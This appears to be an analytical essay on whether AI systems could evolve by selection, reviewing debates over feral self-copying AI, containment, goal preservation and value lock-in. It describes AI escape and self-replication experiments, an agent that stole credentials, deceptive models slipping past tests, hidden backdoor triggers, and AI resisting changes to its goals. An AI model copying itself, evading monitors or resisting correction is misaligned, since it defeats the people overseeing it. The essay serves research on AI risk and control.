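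The two sides are partly using the word "selfish" differently. In Dawkins's sense, a gene is selfish if it has effects that get it copied. The genes for a poodle's fluffy fur are selfish in this sense, but that doesn't make the poodle selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that Dawkins's sense applies to domesticated AI, but say this implies nothing about whether an AI system will seek power. This is a sound objection to any argument that infers selfish machines from selection alone.

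Harm is also easier to stop when people are responsible for it, since a court can fine a tobacco company. But breeding can produce a system that can survive without its breeder. Suppose a criminal seeking profit selects agents for their skill at avoiding detection and surviving on other people's computers. Those agents could keep spreading after the criminal lost interest or went to prison. Boudry himself finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose.

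### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply from the original authors. Quillette had published a longer version of his case for general readers in May, titled *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In the letter, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls the paper's account of how close it is "overstated".

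Müller and colleagues begin their reply with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

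Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also notes that several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a special rule, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested.

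The Rio principle asks only for cost-effective measures, so Boudry's objection is stronger against some measures than others. Banning the release of self-copying agents would sacrifice little, since few useful products depend on them. Central control of every kind of AI copying would sacrifice a great deal, and anyone who proposes it needs to weigh that loss as well as the worst outcome.

Müller and colleagues find it alarming that their "intuition" matches that of Hendrycks, who has worked on AI directly. Boudry replies that judging these risks also requires what biologists and psychologists know about goals. That's a reasonable complaint about AI engineers, but a strange one about Müller and colleagues, since two of the three are evolutionary biologists. Neither side has calculated how long a dangerous form of AI evolution would take, so agreement between experts doesn't settle the matter.

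The reply proposes a mechanism, not in the earlier paper, by which deception would help start evolution instead of resulting from it. An AI that deceives people can gain leverage over them and use it to acquire more abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary.

Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. In his view, they produce lies in situations where a person would because they learned from text by people who lie. In his earlier essay, he wrote that deception probably lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain models that show it, and he cited Will Rinehart's observation that models keep scoring better on alignment tests.

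The mechanism in the reply would work even if AI systems only appeared to deceive. A lie that gets an agent a password works equally well whether the agent has a hidden purpose or is imitating a character in a novel. Retraining acts only against the deception that developers notice. If 100 of 1,000 versions are deceptive and tests expose 90 of them, the deceptive share falls from 10% to about 1%, but the remaining ten may share a feature that hid them from the tests, and their copies could inherit it.

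The two sides also argued about a comparison with COVID. In their PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry pointed out that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had spent hundreds of millions of years evolving in wild hosts, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accepted this difference but said they had meant that all conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people were known before 2020, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

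Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route in advance. Many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic, and a ban on markets that sell exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. He is probably right that "all" is too strong, but a rule can be worthwhile even if it blocks only the most likely routes.

### From a warning to an audit

A week after the reply, Rana and Singh tried to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems usable for regulators. They proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines an AI model together with the software and services around it, and listed five properties to look for. The last column of the table adds what a single successful test of self-copying would show about each property.

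| Property | Examples from Rana and Singh | Would one successful copying test demonstrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system starts new instances by itself | Yes, under the conditions of the test |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist | Only for whatever the copy receives |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making new tools | No |
| Selection | Rewards, popularity, profit, survival, evasion | No, because a single system has no rivals |
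| Access to the outside world | Browsers, cloud computing, robots | Only for the access the test allows |

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records, which show the prompts, memories, tools and adapters of each version. Auditors could use these records to help measure selection. If they knew which version came from which, how often each one lied in tests and how many descendants it had, they could calculate the covariance in the Price equation. A positive covariance that persisted over several generations would be a warning that lying, or something that accompanies it, was helping versions to spread.

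Rana and Singh then list conditions for release. An agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers must be able to revoke each variant, keep independent logs of risky actions, and check that the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

These conditions are clearer than a general demand for control, but most are prohibitions rather than measured thresholds. Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation, or how many generations, would make a system too evolvable to release. The records would also be incomplete, because escaped agents and most criminals wouldn't report an agent's descendants.

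### Copying without permission

Müller and colleagues cite self-copying experiments from Pan and colleagues in 2025 and from a 2026 preprint, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that in one test of this kind, the AI found a weakness in its target about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time, and copied itself in 88% of cases. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

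The 88% is high enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure the chance that an AI system would spread on the internet. It probably overstates what the system could do alone, because the testers supplied ready-made tools for the copying step. Outside the test, the system would also have to keep running after copying itself to a computer whose owner might notice the extra load.

Hintze instead tested whether language models can write the kind of self-copying program used in his experiments. Five of nine leading commercial models wrote a working one whose offspring also reproduced. So did two of seven mid-sized open models, but none of the 18 models he ran on local machines. These programs produce tiny networks, not copies of the model that wrote them. Hintze says it remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a new one. Even with one of the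 smallest pretrained language models, training the offspring took billions of words and word fragments and days of computing, and it acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

Copying a weight file takes far fewer resources, but the copy needs hardware to run on. Hintze expects that a current large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because it needs so much storage and computing power, though he notes that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

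### From copies to an evolving population

A system that copies itself starts a growing population only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average. Suppose each escaped copy tries to reach three other computers before someone deletes it, and 37% of attempts succeed. Each copy then leaves 1.11 successors on average, and the population reaches 1,000 copies after about 66 rounds unless early bad luck ends it. If defenders block half of the attempts that would have succeeded, each copy leaves only 0.56 successors, and an escape leads to about 1.25 further copies on average before the line dies out.

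All the copies so far are the same, so none of this involves evolution. But suppose one new copy in 1,000 inherits a change that raises its success rate from 37% to 80%. Even with half of those successes blocked, the variant leaves 1.2 successors on average, so its line can grow. Such a variant would appear about once in 800 escapes and would have only about a 44% chance of surviving its first rounds, so a lasting outbreak would take roughly 1,800 escapes. For the same reason, epidemiologists worry about animal viruses that repeatedly infect people but don't yet spread well among them.

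A single escape is therefore less catastrophic than some people imagine, but escapes still matter even though each one dies out. The result also depends heavily on inherited variation. Without the one-in-1,000 change, 1,800 escapes would produce about 2,250 additional copies before the copying stopped.

Self-copying may even reduce variation. Hintze also tested small models that copied and mutated their own weights. Some lineages accumulated damage until they failed, some stopped mutating, and others adapted a little and then stalled. Selection often favors lower mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. A population of exact copies could still be a serious nuisance, but it would not get better at escaping deletion unless its members changed their prompts, tools or memories and passed on those changes.

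### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI and finds their history reassuring. A new virus often has an early advantage because defenders don't recognize it, but they update their software long before the virus has infected every computer. This arms race has continued for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He accepts that attempts to eradicate feral AI would favor strains that evade them, but he expects another arms race and not the end of the world.

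Most computer viruses don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich note. The arms race has mainly been between virus writers and defenders, and when defenders blocked a virus, a programmer had to write the next improvement. Some viruses do alter their own code, as Boudry mentions, but usually to disguise themselves in ways their programmers planned. The history of computer viruses is therefore good evidence that defenders can contain programs that copy themselves, but much weaker evidence about programs that also improve.

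In some respects AI would be easier to stop than a computer virus. A virus may be a few kilobytes long and run unnoticed on an old laptop. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and would then need a large amount of specialized hardware to run. But an AI agent can look for new weaknesses without waiting for a programmer. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay points to the break-in at Hugging Face, where an agent system built on OpenAI models escaped its test environment, stole credentials and moved between public services over a weekend. The reader calls this self-preservation and replication. The break-in shows that agents can spread across computers without permission, but the reader's account gives no evidence that later copies inherited improvements and displaced earlier ones.

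AI might also stay fairly tame after an escape. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them, because breeders shaped their ancestors. AI has no wild ancestors, so any escaped AI would start with whatever docility its developers had given it. How long that docility lasted would depend on how much it reduced copying. If one copy in 1,000 lacked it and therefore left 10% more copies, the copies without it would make up half the population after 72 generations. That would take almost a century and a half for dogs that breed every two years, but three days for software that replaced itself every hour.

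Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits that people are an exception, having probably wiped out several species of large animals in the late Pleistocene. People who fear advanced AI have a similar contest in mind, with one side far more intelligent than the other. Boudry answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. Clark likewise expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, where some may operate beyond human control and people may need agents of their own. The defenders would have to be about as capable as the systems they hunted, so people would be breeding AI for the same cognitive capacity that, according to the PNAS paper, makes control harder.

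## Could goals be held fixed indefinitely?

An AI that developers have made docile might stay docile longer if it tried to. People can screen changes to the systems they control, but not the changes an escaped AI makes to its own code. An escaped AI's goals might stay the same only if it had a reason to preserve them and a reliable way to do so.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems would generally have a reason to keep their goals unchanged. Suppose an AI wants to prove theorems and could become one that wants to make paper clips. If it stays as it is, it expects to prove 1,000 more theorems. If it changes, it expects to prove ten and make a billion paper clips. It has to choose using its current goal, which gives paper clips no value, so it turns down the change.

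This argument doesn't depend on selection, so it would apply even if only one AI existed. It also weakens Berglas's story of the paper-clip maker that loses its goal through a random error, because an AI that foresaw such an error would have a reason to prevent it.

The argument assumes that the AI cares about theorems themselves and not just about meeting its own targets. Otherwise, it could switch to a target it had already met. The argument also assumes that the AI can foresee which changes would alter its goal, which is hard if the goal isn't written down anywhere, and that it has a fairly consistent goal to protect. In a talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro considers a chess program that must also play checkers and decide how to weigh the two games. He expects self-improving systems to settle such conflicts with a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable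 it is. A language model whose aims vary with its prompt may be far from having such a function.

Omohundro calls these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to remove them. He also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. For example, an AI that expects blackmail might make itself hate giving in so much that it never would. Potential blackmailers who could verify the change would leave the AI alone, and it might achieve more of what it originally wanted.

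It is unclear whether current models resist changes to their goals. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model's refusals could become so stable that only large changes to its weights would reverse them. But Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less cautious just from reading its own notes.

Even if every AI protected its goals perfectly, so that no new goals appeared, selection could still act on the population because AIs with different goals could compete.

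### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself must make sure that the improved version shares its goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the ideal case as an agent that "tiles", meaning that it builds a successor with the same goal, which builds another, and so on. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent could prove that its successors would keep its goal, and ran into a problem in mathematical logic.

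Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every future action in advance, because the successor will face situations that the agent hasn't thought of. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to use that system to show that the system's own proofs are reliable.

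By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. The agent could therefore get this guarantee only for actions it could already prove safe. If it had the guarantee for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would be worthless.

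The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system of proof. That successor can trust a still weaker one, but a lineage that starts with 100 such levels can't continue past them. A reader of the 2013 work suggested that the agent could instead require every successor to keep exactly the same rules, but wondered whether this would be too severe, since no successor could then improve its basic logic.

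Löb's theorem doesn't stop present AI systems from building successors, because they test their successors rather than prove them safe. Testing leaves some risk of error, which accumulates over many changes. If an AI modifies itself a billion times and each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving. For a 99% chance, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion, far lower than ordinary testing could confirm.

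Tests of an agent may also be a poor guide to its descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. They studied ability, not goals, but an agent that behaved well could likewise have descendants that didn't. An AI might refuse to take such risks, which would slow its progress. Or it might be good enough at programming to improve itself but not good enough at logic to see the risk.

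### Lock-in

One answer to these risks is to keep a record of the original goals and check every later version against it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and that AGI-based institutions could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

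People preserve constitutions and holy books for centuries, but later readers disagree about what they mean and may stop caring about them. An institution run by AI could store its values much more completely, and its staff would not have to die and be replaced by successors with other opinions. Digital error correction would protect the stored information, and copies in many places would protect it against fires and floods. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt the institution.

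Those exceptions matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose ten archives each have an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the institution replaces any it loses. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, so the risk remains tiny even over a million years. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of a war that destroys everything, the institution will almost certainly not last 100,000 years. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the risk of such a war to about one in 100 million per year. It would therefore need enough power to stop anyone from starting one, and to stop rivals with other goals from growing strong enough to replace it.

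An institution trying to hold goals fixed would also have to decide how much its AI systems could learn. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme option of preventing any reasoning that might change the systems' values, which would end progress in philosophy. A reader asked how that would work, since using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. An institution that gave up both philosophical and technological progress might be very stable, but it would be vulnerable to anyone who hadn't.

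*Weak point in “most important century”*, a blogger's post about his own series arguing that this century could shape the far future, identifies lock-in as one of the series' weakest parts. It calls the series' main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and lock-in* partly fills that gap. The case for storing values is strong because it depends on methods engineers already use, but the case for an institution that keeps interpreting them correctly is weaker because nobody has built anything like one.

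### Copied minds as one organism

If an AI's goals were stored in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let the rest of the AI learn. A trained network has no such file, so the institution would have to preserve the whole system. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described a way to do this for emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain in enough detail to do its work.

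An operator could save an emulation in a good state, perhaps rested and alert, start a copy of it for each task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Experience might change a copy's values, but the copy is deleted before it can pass the change on. Suppose an emulation has a 1% chance each day of drifting away from its original loyalties. If it works for a year without being restored, it has a 97% chance of drifting. If the operator restores the saved state every night, no more than about 1% of the copies will have drifted at any time, even after a thousand years.

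Most people would object to being deleted every evening, so Shulman expects the method to suit emulations that care more about a shared cause than about their own survival, or that think they survive as long as another copy does. He calls a group of such copies a superorganism, like a beehive or a body whose cells die for the good of the whole.

He thinks competition would favor superorganisms. They could staff every job with workers in their best state of the day, and they could test a new kind of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. When emulations are cheap to copy, their wages should fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware, and even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one lineage outbid the others. Superorganisms would also be formidable in war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90%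 of the attackers, a population of individuals would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

This gives a lineage stable goals, but selection continues between superorganisms. Training experiments are also a very strong form of selection. If the operator keeps the most productive of a million copies as the new template, every later copy inherits whatever else distinguished that one. Shulman expects the operator to test the template's loyalty exhaustively before using it, but each new template is another chance for the goals to change.

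Shulman recognizes that competition would push superorganisms to take such chances, including making alterations that raised productivity but might cause insanity or a change of values. They could escape this pressure by forming what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority with no rivals. They would have to trust each other's promises, so Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with copies from every member. Inspectors could send only short public messages, to make it hard to hide a code in them. They would also regularly be reset to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently.

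The same methods could protect a democratic constitution or create a permanent dictatorship, with one loyal copy watching every citizen. Shulman also warns that selection might give emulations inhuman values before they form a singleton, so fixing their goals is useful only if those goals are still good when it happens.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written extensively about Landry's reasoning, argue that no such authority could keep its goals in the long run. Their argument concerns what they call fully autonomous AI, which maintains itself without people. Such an AI would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on, and keep learning as its surroundings changed.

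Landry and Ellen claim that even a single AI that has to keep replacing its hardware is a population, made up of its hardware parts. The parts differ in the software they store and in their physical details, and some of those differences affect how long a part lasts or how many similar parts the system builds. Selection therefore acts on every physical effect the parts have, including effects that nobody intended or noticed. Because the machines need different conditions from people, Landry and Ellen expect these effects to combine to make the world uninhabitable for people.

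The AI could try to keep its goals fixed with a controller that detects changes, predicts their effects, compares them with those goals and makes corrections. Landry and Ellen reply that the controller is itself made of parts and can model only a tiny share of what the parts do. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts have about 500,000 possible pairs, ten thousand have about 50 million, and larger groups can interact too.

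They also point out that errors are harder to define at higher levels. A flipped bit is an error if it differs from a reference copy, but whether the word "kill" is an error depends on the sentence, which might be about a film or about defeating a bill in parliament. A neural network might behave perfectly until it receives a particular input. They cite research showing that an attacker can hide such a trigger so well that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. A system that keeps learning has no fixed reference copy at all. And if the controller develops a fault, something else has to correct it, and that corrector would need a corrector of its own.

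Landry and Ellen think superior intelligence might not help an AI keep its goals fixed. The parasite *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat them and the parasite can reproduce. A rat is far more capable than a single-celled parasite, but it doesn't notice the change. Landry and Ellen admit that the comparison is incomplete, because a variant inside an AI might help its host. But they think this makes matters worse, because the restrictions that protect people would then burden the AI, and selection would remove them.

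### Redundancy, an immune system and the sun

In the comments on these essays, one reader proposed protecting the controller with redundancy and making it the only autonomous part of the system. Everything else could change and adapt, but could not maintain or copy itself. The same reader thought that Landry and Ellen's argument proved too much, since it seemed to imply that no preference could last except a preference for survival.

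Redundancy answers the claim that correctors need an endless series of further correctors, because a few controllers can correct each other. Suppose each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of developing a fault on any day, and the sound controllers can repair the rest overnight as long as they are a majority. Three controllers lose their majority about once in 900 years, five about once in 270,000 years and seven about once in 78 million. But redundancy protects controllers from shared faults no better than it protects stored files. If a fault that strikes all of them has a one-in-ten-million chance per day, the system fails after about 27,000 years on average, even with seven controllers. Landry and Ellen's argument is stronger here, because controllers that learn from the same world could all learn the same mistake.

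Landry and Ellen are also right that modelling is incomplete, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because a controller doesn't have to predict every effect if it can detect the ones that matter before they do much harm. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking air molecules. Variants also become easier to detect as they spread. If a variant makes up one in a million parts, an inspector who checks 5,000 parts at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. At one in 1,000, the chance is 99%. A variant with a 10% advantage would take more than 70 generations to grow from one in a million to one in 1,000. But the inspector has to be able to recognize the variant, so hidden triggers are the strongest part of the argument. The research on triggers is about attackers who plant them deliberately, and Landry and Ellen haven't shown that selection would produce them.

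Another reader imagined an AI that supervises all other AIs and acts "like an immune system", stopping natural selection before it starts. The reader doubted that such a system would evolve by itself in a form that also kept people alive, so people would have to build it deliberately. It would be at a disadvantage in an arms race, because a single self-copying program that got past it would be enough to defeat it. If ten such programs appeared each year and the supervisor missed one in 1,000, it would fail about once a century. Ellen replied by asking whether any AI could predict what code it would later learn, or all the tiny changes that would occur as it rebuilt its hardware.

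A more confident reader thought that an AI with good goals would see the danger and choose a policy that avoided it, even if that meant shutting down every AI, including itself. It could also give its successor enough error correction to last practically until the end of the universe. Ellen accused this reader of treating error correction as magic. Her criticism is fair if the reader meant only the stored code. But Ellen's side also can't assume that an AI far better than people at predicting consequences would fail to manage a danger people have already described.

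Landry and Ellen give little argument for their claim that the outcome would be lethal. Making silicon chips requires lethal temperatures of around 1,400 °C, but people live safely near the factories because the heat stays inside. One reader pointed out that the machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that people and machines might come to depend on each other. Ellen answered that some machines would always stay behind, and that people would have nothing useful to offer them. This assumes that no authority could keep the machines away, which the argument was supposed to show.

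The case for a particular timescale is weaker still. A reader compared the argument to saying that the second law of thermodynamics will eventually cause human extinction, which is true but leaves out how long it will take. This reader expected so little selection and so few errors that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Ellen estimated that people would die out within "at most hundreds of years", but left calculations of the rate to others. One supporting argument is that if energy use kept growing as it has over the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The same calculation would apply to a civilization whose goals never changed, so it is not evidence of how fast selection would act.

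### Selection by containment

Trying to stop AI systems from spreading can also change which ones spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect containment selects for the systems that evade it, and Boudry accepts this.

Suppose a search program deletes 99% of ordinary escaped copies each week, but only half of those with a feature that hides them. At first, one copy in 10,000 has the feature. If the survivors multiply back to the original number between searches, hidden copies make up 0.5% of the population after the first search, 20% after the second and 93% after the third. Within about a month, the share of copies the program deletes each week would fall from 99% to about 50%.

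Containment doesn't have to be perfect to avoid this, but it has to be good enough against the copies that are hardest to find. Suppose each survivor can leave at most ten copies between weekly searches. The ordinary copies then decline by a factor of ten each week, while the hidden ones, half of which survive, increase up to fivefold. If the search caught 95% of the hidden copies, they would at least halve every week and die out too. New features could still make copies even harder to find, but this would be less likely if the defenders left fewer copies alive and those copies could change less.

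If a permanent institution were set up to keep goals fixed, its inspectors would remove the systems whose changed goals were easy to see. After enough rounds, the remaining changes would be the ones that inspectors tended to miss. Restoring every system to a saved state avoids this problem because it also removes the changes that nobody has noticed.

### Tying AI's reproduction to people's

AI systems might also stay compatible with people if neither could reproduce without the other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers this possibility. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now reproduce only inside cells, so they generally do well only if the cells do.

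Rainey, a microbiologist, argues that people can impose such a partnership from outside before the partners depend on each other. He describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and one red, that shared 60 small wells. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers picked half the wells and used bacteria from each to start two new ones. When they picked wells at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells with the most even mixture of colors, both strains survived.

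The experiment is evidence that selection among the parts need not eventually defeat control of the whole. The researchers measured only the color of each well and discarded the worst half, so they didn't need to understand the bacteria or track individual cells. But color is easy to measure, and the bacteria could not fake the reading or leave their wells.

Rainey imagines a rule that everyone must carry an AI device and that parents must copy its contents to their children's devices. Devices that helped their owners raise more children would leave more copies. He expects that people and devices would become increasingly dependent on each other, until the partnership could continue without the rule. Parents already pass on old phones with their apps and subscriptions, and he considers the transition "imminently realizable".

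The partnership would work only if the AI had no other way to reproduce. Mitochondria can't move between families, but a company can update a billion phones overnight, and a program that spread this way wouldn't depend on anyone's children. Selection through families would also be slow. At 25 years per generation, a device with a 3% advantage would take almost 6,000 years to spread from one family in 1,000 to half of all families. And a device that gives its owner more children doesn't necessarily make the owner's life better.

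Rainey worries that a government or religious group that controlled what passed between the devices could use them to manipulate people's behavior for generations. The rule would also take away people's freedom to choose their own device or go without one.

### No selection, or too little to matter

The claim that selection won't change an AI's goals can mean either that no selection will occur or that selection will be too weak to matter during the period in question. Much of Landry and Ellen's disagreement with their critics comes from treating these as the same claim.

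Selection is absent only if the covariance between goals and reproductive success in the Price equation is exactly zero, and Landry and Ellen are right that nobody could guarantee this for a huge physical system that keeps rebuilding itself. Their critics need to show only that selection would be too weak to change the goals much. Whether it would be depends on how large a reproductive advantage some goals have over others and on the number of generations.

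The table shows the largest advantage an unwanted variant could have and still make up no more than one in 1,000 of the population, if it starts at one in a million. This assumes that copies inherit the variant exactly and that nobody removes it.

| What is replaced, and how often | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, every five years | 41% | 0.35% | 0.0035% |
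| Model versions, every three months | 1.7% | 0.017% | 0.00017% |
| Running instances, every hour | 0.0008% | 0.000008% | 0.00000008% |

The weaker claim is quite safe for a century if only hardware is replaced. If instances are replaced every hour and inherit from one another, it fails even within a century unless the selective advantage is tiny. The reader who expected no measurable effect before the sun explodes was thinking of about five billion years. Over that time, an advantage of one part in 100 million would have a measurable effect even if only hardware were replaced, and only every five years. Selection being weak isn't enough to keep a goal fixed for that long, so the reader's case has to depend on preventing or removing inherited changes.

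Deleting copies whose goals have changed is also selection, and it favors the original goal. If a variant leaves 3% more copies per generation than the original and inspectors delete 5% of its copies, it ends up with about 2% fewer and gradually disappears. The inspectors can miss 95% of the variant's copies each generation and still eliminate it, as long as they keep inspecting and the variant doesn't become harder to find. If the variant left twice as many copies as the original, they would have to delete more than half of them.
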